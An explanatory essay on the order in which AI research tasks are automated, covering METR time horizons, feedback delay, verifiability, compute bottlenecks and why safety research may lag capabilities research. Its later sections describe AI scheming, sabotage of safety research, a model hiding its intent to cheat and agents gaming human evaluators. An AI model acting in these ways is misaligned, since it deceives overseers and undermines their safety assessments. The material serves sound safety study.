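# Which AI Research Tasks Are Automated First: Task Length, Feedback and the Order of Automation

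## Research tasks, time horizons and feedback loops

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building AI systems, improving them and making them safe. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, including writing code, launching experiments and summarizing results. The leading companies want to automate the rest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

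Researchers commonly divide AI R&D by its purpose. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research aims to keep them from causing harm, and includes alignment research, which tries to make them pursue what people intend. The same AI model can help with all of this, but probably not equally well or soon, because research tasks differ in how long they take, how quickly they produce results and how well people can judge those results.

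The order of automation matters because a safety method helps only if it is ready when a dangerous system arrives. Jan Wehner illustrates this with two imagined futures in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*. In World 1, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, and a single year brings advances comparable to those between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research needs new concepts and has few clear signals of success, so its large speedup comes only in 2032, when it is already far behind. In World 2, safety research speeds up in 2030, and researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Capabilities research depends mostly on increasing computing power, so extra labour from AI does little for it until 2032, after the key safety problems have been solved.

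Wehner judges World 2 a lot safer, which seems right. The dates and the factor of ten are only illustrative, and Wehner grants that cumulative progress is what matters. Wehner also raises a more serious reservation: one advance in AI might speed up every area of research at nearly the same time, which would make the order in which they speed up matter much less.

### What AI research consists of

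Predicting which parts of AI R&D machines will take over first requires a list of those parts. The US government's database of occupations, O\*NET, is too coarse for this. Its first task for a computer research scientist is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything the job involves. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides a finer list. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

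Suppose a team works on post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model already trained on a large amount of text.

- **Decide:** the team picks which experiment to run next.
- **Design:** it chooses the data and the comparison that would show whether a new training recipe works.
- **Build:** an engineer writes the code for the experiment.
- **Run:** someone watches the training run, catches faults as they emerge and gets the run back on course.
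- **Analyze:** the team looks for patterns across several runs.
- **Communicate:** someone writes a memo of the main takeaways, which colleagues read before they decide what to try next.

A team that tests whether a model conceals its misbehaviour goes through the same phases. Epoch AI split a task further wherever AI might take over its parts at very different times, so the list suits questions about the order of automation. However, the list describes research as people do it now, and AI systems that pass results to one another in some other form may never need the memo.

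"Automation" can mean three things here. AI assists with a task when it speeds up parts of a person's work, for example by suggesting hypotheses or finding a bug. It automates a task when it completes the task from a general request while a person at most supervises and approves. It automates a whole research process only when it also chooses the tasks and carries the results from one phase to the next, as in the teams of artificial researchers that Chan and colleagues place at the most automated end of their range.

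AI can automate much of a team's work without speeding up its research much. If an agent (an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor) writes all of a team's experiment code, the team may still move only as fast as its members can choose experiments and its computers can run them. A large speedup also does not require full automation. Wehner counts a field as ten times faster if one year with AI brings the progress of ten years with current tools, however much of the work people still do.

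### Task length, feedback delay and verifiability

Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task without AI. That time depends on what counts as one task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, doesn't count work that many people could do in parallel as one long task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

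The length of a task also depends on who does it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents' performance fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times, so METR's task lengths are best read as the time a competent newcomer to the code would need.

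Feedback delay is the time between taking an action, such as starting an experiment, and seeing the result. Verifiability is how easily and reliably one can tell whether a result is good. Feedback delay, verifiability and task length can vary independently, but discussions of automation often conflate them, perhaps because long projects tend to have results that are slow to arrive and hard to judge.

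A programmer may need a week to rewrite a data-processing library, but can run tests after every change and find out within seconds whether the code still works. This long task has almost no feedback delay, and the result is easy to verify if the tests are good.

Changing the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step alters a model, takes one line of code. But a team may have to wait a month for a training run to finish before it gets a clear number showing whether the change helps at full scale.

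A researcher might spend an afternoon writing a two-page argument that a certain training method cannot produce a model that deceives its makers. Colleagues might reply within the hour, but their replies would settle little, because no safe experiment tests the claim directly and competent people can go on disagreeing about it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, calls such work conceptual research and considers "humans think about it" a comparatively weak way to evaluate anything. More computing power could shorten a month-long training run, but it would not help resolve this kind of disagreement.

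Even careful people confuse task length with feedback quality. In the discussion under Wehner's post, one commenter argued that task length would become a much bigger obstacle for capabilities research than for alignment research. Once AI systems can do week-long tasks, developers who want to know whether a new system is better must wait while it attempts some. On reflection, the commenter decided that this was a problem of feedback quality instead, which seems right, because an engineer may need only minutes to start such a test but must then wait for the result. Wehner's own model scores the two as separate factors.

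### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Verifiability depends partly on whether anyone can state what success would be. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

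Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. It is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognize one at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. Their main example comes from alignment. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study measurable proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about.

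A task that looks crisp can also have fuzzy parts. In automated red teaming, an AI agent searches for situations in which another model misbehaves. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the findings. Each of these choices affects whether the experiment is valid, which is a fuzzier question than how many failures it found. Forecasters who treat red teaming as one crisp task could easily miss the part that is hard to automate.

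### The time horizon

METR uses task length to measure AI ability. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. Kwa and colleagues' tasks range from a three-second question (which of four files is a shell script?) to jobs of many hours, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that suits values differing by large factors. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on estimates. AI agents then attempt every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

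The last step is to fit a curve for each model. METR assumes that the probability of success *p* is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the logarithm of task length *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fit yields two numbers for each model, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

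$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so with a slope of 1, a model's 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon. A flatter curve makes that fraction smaller.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenfold difference. These two horizons imply a slope of about 0.6, which means that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. Raising the odds from even to four to one therefore takes more than three halvings.

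Some of this flatness reflects real unreliability, and some comes from the choice of curve. The logistic function predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR checked this by recalculating the horizons as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. With these strictly better results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, so neither is very informative without the other.

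The formula also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

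A 50% time horizon describes average performance, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human hours, not how long an AI runs. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people, and how long they run depends heavily on the agent. On one set of programming tasks, *AgentTime* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes almost regardless of how complex the task was, whereas Anthropic's Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a run on MirrorCode, a software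 engineering benchmark, in which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention. That figure alone does not show how long a person would have needed.

All of METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, so they are at the crisp end of the spectrum. A 12-hour horizon on such tasks is weak evidence that a model can choose a research direction when that choice would take a person 12 hours. Even for crisp tasks, METR (2026) warns against assuming that people can hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon. Some tasks that demand reliability and are hard to verify are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

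Taken literally, the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would put its 98% horizon at about one minute. That figure is unreliable, since Kwa and colleagues did not trust their data to fix a horizon even at 95%, but it suggests why being able to check an answer matters. If a test exposes wrong answers immediately, an agent that succeeds half the time is already useful, because someone can discard the failures and try again. Without such a test, the failures stay in the research, and people who build on it can't tell which results are wrong.

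## How task length and feedback determine what AI can take over

### Accumulating errors

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *q* to the power *n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has even odds of finishing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.9% right has even odds on 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that an improvement that barely shows on short tasks can therefore let an agent finish tasks many times longer.

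The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is again the 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

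Take an agent with a horizon of 12 hours, about METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and a task that would fill a person's 40-hour week. The half-life formula gives

$$p = 2^{-40/12} \approx 0.10$$

METR's logistic curve, which has a slope of about 0.6 for this model, gives a different answer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (40/12)^{0.6}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2.06} \approx 0.33$$

The agent would complete a tenth of week-long tasks if its failure rate were constant, and a third of them under the other curve. On short tasks, a constant failure rate is the more optimistic assumption. It would put the 80% horizon at nearly 4 hours, more than three times the 1 hour 10 minutes that METR found. Real agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and their success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer.

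Ord accepted this in 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, *k*, to the formula:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. On the 40-hour task, an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.6 has a 24% chance of success, while a person with the same horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would have a 34% chance.

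The failure rate may fall because an agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes, so that one still on course after ten hours has probably dealt with the worst problems. It may also fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that never recovers from a mistake and has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and 3 hours on the other half would complete 49% of 12-hour tasks and 38% of 40-hour tasks, even though its failure rate on any single task never changes. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others, which suggests that differences in difficulty explain a good part of the pattern. The distinction matters in practice because a second attempt helps an agent that made a mistake but not one that lacks a skill the task requires.

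There is also some evidence that failure rates can rise during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, to test only whether they could carry out many steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. METR's agents can run their code and see it fail, which may be why they do better as a task goes on.

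These figures for a 40-hour task are extrapolations, since METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The task lengths are also noisy, and one rough correction for that noise lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon slightly. With those values, the logistic curve gives a success rate of about 22% at 40 hours and the half-life formula gives less than 3%, so the gap between them remains.

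### Cheap checks and error recovery

An agent that can find its own mistakes with little effort can recover from most of them. Ryan Greenblatt builds on this in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. His argument concerns software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need only ideas already on the internet. An agent can write tests for such a task, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat for as long as someone pays for the computing, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project.

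Greenblatt stresses that cheap checking helps twice: developers can train a model on such tasks, and the model can check itself while it works. This leads to a ranking of tasks by who can check them:

- **The agent can check its own work.** An example is making a program faster without changing its output.
- **Developers can score the result, but the agent cannot easily check it.** An example is predicting the outcome of an experiment that the developers have already run.
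- **Nobody can check the result cheaply.** An example is choosing a research agenda.

Greenblatt judges that performance drops much more when an agent can't check its own work than when developers can't score that work. If so, a long task is easy to automate only when the agent can check its progress along the way, even if developers have a good way to score the task for training.

Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from trials in early 2026, in which agents worked on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. With only an hour or two of written guidance and occasional nudges, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. From these and other demonstrations, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. But on randomly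 chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seemed two or three times shorter than on METR's. Greenblatt did not disclose the projects, and these are one researcher's estimates, but the long MirrorCode run mentioned earlier is broadly consistent with them.

Greenblatt also argues that the horizon on these tasks can grow faster than exponentially. An agent that repaired every mistake could handle tasks of any length, so as agents approach that point, each doubling of the horizon should come more easily than the last. A small extension of the half-life formula helps to test this. If an agent makes *m* mistakes per hour of task and repairs a share *r* of them, only the rest are fatal, and its horizon is

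$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{m(1 - r)}$$

If an agent makes one mistake every two hours and repairs 90% of them, its horizon is about 14 hours. At a 99% repair rate the horizon is 139 hours, and at 99.9% it is nearly 1,400. If each new generation of models halves the share of mistakes left unrepaired, the horizon doubles each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth faster than exponential requires that share to shrink by a larger factor each time. This is plausible where a test exposes almost every mistake, but much less so where mistakes look like good work.

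Greenblatt thinks the faster growth has already begun on easily verified software tasks. METR's measurements can't show whether this is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models fit them equally well but disagree strongly about the future. METR noted in January 2026 that one assumption about how fast doublings get easier could move a well-known forecast of automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

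Greenblatt thinks that not many AI research tasks are easy to verify. If so, much of this matters little for AI research. The tasks that are easy to verify include writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification, building well-specified internal tools, and testing prompts against a benchmark that takes little compute to run. Optimizing a full-scale training run is hard to verify, because only experiments that use a lot of compute can show whether the optimized version still works. Building training environments for other models may also be hard to verify, since it is difficult to tell a good environment from a flawed one.

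Greenblatt gave agents an AI research problem that was easy to check but that people had already optimized heavily. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They mostly tweaked what was there, and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the amount of progress is out of date. The contrast with the software projects is more informative, because those were also easy to check, and the same agents got much less done when the task needed new ideas.

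Tests can also miss what people care about. A summary in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. An agent that spends a month working to pass such tests will pass them, but may produce code that nobody wants to build on.

### Feedback in training

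Feedback also determines what models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Short tasks provide many more scores in the same amount of agent time. A million hours of agent work allow six million attempts at ten-minute tasks, but only ten thousand at hundred-hour tasks.

Each of those ten thousand scores also provides less information per hour of work, because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit however long the attempt took. If the model passes only 1% of the time, a score carries about 0.08 bits on average. A failure also doesn't show which of the many decisions in those hundred hours was wrong. Developers can score intermediate steps as well, but they must then know what good ones look like.

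Training agents on research tasks can also take more computing power, because an attempt may include experiments that use far more than the agent itself. Greenblatt expects that developers generally can't give agents in training the resources they would use in real research. If a score takes a month to arrive, developers also have to either delay training or use feedback on a version of the model that they have already replaced.

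Developers can train models most intensively on short tasks that a program can score. How much of the resulting skill carries over to other work is perhaps the most important open question about the order of automation. If nearly all of it carries over, verifiability matters little in the long run, because models could learn judgement on short, easily scored tasks and use it on tasks that are long or hard to score.

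METR found that horizons grew exponentially at similar rates in several domains, as one would expect if much of the progress is general, but their lengths differed widely. In January 2026, it reported that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had poor vision. That gap is between five and seven doublings. If both domains double every four months, roughly the recent pace on METR's tasks, computer use would be about two years behind software.

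Screen use is a poor guide to research judgement, though, because better vision might close that gap quickly. Greenblatt offers a more direct but informal observation that models' judgement in unclear cases improves more slowly than their general ability to act as agents, and doesn't transfer well between domains. In Greenblatt's view, a model acquires judgement in a domain either from reinforcement learning in that domain or from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Where reinforcement learning is impractical, progress would have to come from pretraining, which Greenblatt guesses advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

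Greenblatt also gives reasons to expect more transfer in future. Skill in using a small computing budget might carry over fairly easily to a large one, and developers can do some training in which the experiments use many times more computing than running the agent does.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties of a task that matter for automation: cheap verification, a clear specification, fast feedback, plentiful training data, and how many fields the work draws on. These tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell from observation which one holds automation back. Programming scores well on nearly all of them, so rapid progress there doesn't show how well AI would do on a task with fast feedback but no clear specification.

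### Waiting for experiments

Even an agent that makes no mistakes has to wait for results. Consider a research cycle in which people spend five days designing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the outcome, and AI cuts this to half a day. The overall speedup depends on how long the experiment runs:

| Length of experiment | Cycle without AI | Cycle with AI | Speedup | Speedup if the human part took no time |
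|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5.08 days | 0.58 days | 8.7 times | 61 times |
| 3 days | 8 days | 3.5 days | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 30 days | 35 days | 30.5 days | 1.15 times | 1.17 times |

The same AI, doing the same work equally well, speeds up one team almost ninefold and another by 15%. Making the AI faster would barely help the team with 30-day experiments.

AI can run experiments in parallel, but this saves time only when the team knows in advance what it wants to test. A team comparing twelve training recipes can test them all at once and learn in 30 days what would take a year one at a time. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, twelve of them still take a year.

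Parallel runs also need computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as one of two main obstacles to a rapid acceleration driven by software alone. The other is the months it takes to train each new generation of models. Little computing power is probably idle. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Automated researchers would have to compete with those experiments for computing power or choose better experiments.

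Running smaller experiments helps more. If a 3-day run can replace the 30-day run, the cycle with AI shrinks from 30.5 days to 3.5, a tenth of the original 35. Africa describes a preference at Anthropic for running ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a large model. Eth and Davidson add that experiments need less computing power over time as algorithms improve. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run leading image-recognition systems at constant performance fell by a factor of 18. Faster progress on algorithms could therefore shorten the experiments that slow research down.

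Small experiments don't always predict what happens at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that improvements in pretraining algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over three years, that compounds to factors of about 3 and 16. A team that tested ideas only on small models would have missed much of the gain. However, researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because computing power kept growing and they were looking for them. With less computing power, they might have looked for others.

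Economists would measure the combined effect of these workarounds by how easily research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A direct test would be expensive, because it would involve giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power.

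### The tasks that remain

The research cycle is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose AI does 80% of a team's work ten times faster. The team's work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. The remaining 20% of the work now takes up 71% of the team's time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the work would be only five times faster. A tenfold speedup, the figure in Wehner's scenarios, requires AI to take over more than 90% of the work, however fast the AI is.

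In practice the shares don't stay fixed. When coding takes much less effort, teams write more code and may find ways to use it in place of something scarce. Greenblatt partly made up for agents' poor judgement by having them do projects much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. Greenblatt also believes much current progress comes from fairly routine research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up considerably. The remaining work can also get harder. METR points out that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes a person longer.

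Cunningham and colleagues examine how such bottlenecks affect the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. They write *A* for the efficiency of algorithms, *C* for the capabilities of models and *Ȧ* for the rate at which algorithms improve. They measure each link by its elasticity ε, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. With the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating if

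$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term describes how past improvements affect the search for new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product describes the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find improvements faster. A shortage of computing power for experiments or of human judgement weakens this loop, because gains in capability then speed up improvement less. Automating research is therefore not enough for a lasting acceleration.

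AI may also improve some algorithms and not others. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing costs add up, with efficiencies *A₁* and *A₂*. Overall efficiency is then given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, *A* is 0.5. When AI makes the second process ten times more efficient, *A* rises to 0.91, or 1.8 times its starting value. Improving that process further can never raise *A* to more than twice its starting value, which is another case of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a growth spurt, and it stalls unless AI starts to improve the first process too. They expect larger boosts where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures.

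Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's public models gained 16 points in little over a year, and its engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising, which an average over the whole period would hide.

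The 15% threshold is uncertain enough to change the answer. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times, and with that figure and their other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, list possible bottlenecks in data, computing power, experiments and the range of things AI is good at. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

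Such an acceleration need not extend to everything AI does. The loop requires only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think these could improve quickly, along with other easily checked work such as software and mathematics, while messier domains progress slowly. They allow that the gains might spread, for example if a system built to raise benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most where feedback is scarce.

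## Why safety and capabilities research may be automated at different times

If AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, safety research may fall behind capabilities research, because many of the most important safety results are hard to check. The strongest counterargument is that capabilities research also becomes harder to check as models improve. A misaligned AI might widen the gap by sabotaging safety research, but the arguments below apply even if no AI does so.

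### Three ways of evaluating research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three grades according to how people evaluate it:

- **Number go up:** researchers have a crisp metric and check whether it improves. An example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.
- **Normal science:** researchers ask whether an experiment makes a fair test, whether an interpretation fits the data and what else it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of settling them. Carlsmith credits this to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof.
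- **Conceptual research:** researchers can rely on neither experiments nor formal methods, so they think about a claim and argue over it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism, where disagreements often persist.

Research is graded here by how people can test it, not by how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. The grade can change as new tests become possible. Early writing about AI systems that deceive their makers was conceptual, but researchers can now test some of its claims on real models.

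Capabilities research has many metrics to improve, though it also involves interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Safety research has some metrics too, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users. Much of the rest is normal science. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. In another, researchers penalized a model for stating its intention to cheat, and it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

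Safety research depends heavily on conceptual work. Researchers have to identify how a future system could cause harm, plan how to align systems that don't exist yet, and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If developers can't tell good work of this kind from bad, they will struggle to train AI to do it.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why this may not delay safety research as much as it seems. One is that developers could automate the empirical part of safety research first. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. Automating a lot of empirical work could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI to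 reproduce recent string theory results that the AI has never seen.

The other reason is that companies also want AI to invent products and find treatments for cancer. This work is hard to evaluate too, so they have a commercial incentive to find solutions that might also work for alignment. In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith argued that if nobody knows which methods will automate difficult intellectual work, we should by default expect alignment research to be about as hard to automate as other fields. Carlsmith still expects it to be harder, because its evaluation problems would probably remain under new methods.

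The commercial argument is weaker on timing. During a rapid acceleration, companies might concentrate on automating capabilities research and leave biology until late. They might also wait for models trained on easily scored tasks to become good at everything else, but that might not happen until models are already dangerous. A flawed safety case could lead to a catastrophe, which is far worse than the time and money a developer loses when a training run fails.

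Even conceptual research might not be automated last. It doesn't have to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith considered the best models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. AI might therefore produce good conceptual research fairly early, mixed with bad research that looks equally convincing.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Some research is hard to check because the most informative test is unsafe. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may give misleading results. Giving it to patients is far more informative, but they may die if the drug fails.

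Developers can test capabilities in increasingly direct and risky ways. To train an AI to make money, a developer could reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for raising a company's value by any legal means. Even a reckless developer who went straight to the last test could learn from the result and try again. Similarly, it may be hard to judge whether an idea for improving a model is good, but good ideas eventually raise benchmark scores.

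The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system that might be misaligned and see whether a catastrophe follows. Griffin doubts that safer tests are direct enough. For example, if developers rewarded agents for alignment research that looks good to human evaluators, they would be training the agents to make it look good. More computing power would not provide a safe, direct test. The lack of one may affect only alignment research, whereas rare or delayed rewards affect both alignment and capabilities research.

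Griffin says the argument depends on two unsettled questions: how much today's alignment experiments reveal about systems more capable than people, and how smoothly AI improves. One reader replied that progress has been fast but very continuous, and that the gaps between successive models are shrinking as companies release them more often. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a mistake in a safety method might show up before it can do much harm.

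This is a good reply for problems that grow gradually, such as a model cheating on more of its tasks. It is less reassuring about a misaligned model that behaves well only because it is too weak to gain by misbehaving. Such a model could suddenly start misbehaving once it had the opportunity, even if its capabilities had risen smoothly.

Griffin also points out that nobody can compare the speeds of the two kinds of research exactly, because there is no common unit of progress. Researchers need to know how to align a system of a given capability by the time someone builds it, and safety research could become ten times faster than it is today and still miss that deadline.

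### How automated safety research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues develop these concerns into a longer argument. Griffin contributed to its core content, so the two works don't independently support the same conclusion.

They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves. Their argument has six steps:

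1. The plan works only if the assessments are calibrated. Of all the systems that developers judge to have a 1% risk, about one in a hundred should really be scheming.
2. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers must judge how much results on proxies reveal about the new system.
3. They must also combine many results that may be wrong for the same reasons.
4. People are systematically bad at these judgements. Assessments will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI agents trained by people produce them.
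5. These errors will probably be harder to catch in research done by AI.
6. Later evidence may not correct them in time, because an assessment that is too optimistic can lead to the deployment of a misaligned system.

Developers could then deploy a dangerous system after extensive research had convinced them that it was safe.

The third step is easy to underestimate. Suppose ten papers each find evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, and each result is three times as likely for a safe agent as for a scheming one. Someone who started with even odds and treated the papers as independent would divide the odds of scheming by 3 ten times and conclude that the probability of scheming is about 0.002%.

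Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the tests would come out just as well for a scheming agent as for a safe one. If *a* is the chance that the theory is wrong, *r* is the strength of each result and *n* is the number of papers, the odds of scheming are

$$\text{odds} = a + \frac{1-a}{r^n}$$

With *a* = 0.1, *r* = 3 and *n* = 10, the odds are almost exactly 0.1, so the probability of scheming is about 9%, more than 5,000 times the first estimate. It would stay above 9% however many more papers the agents wrote based on the same theory. Only work that tests the theory or doesn't rely on it would help.

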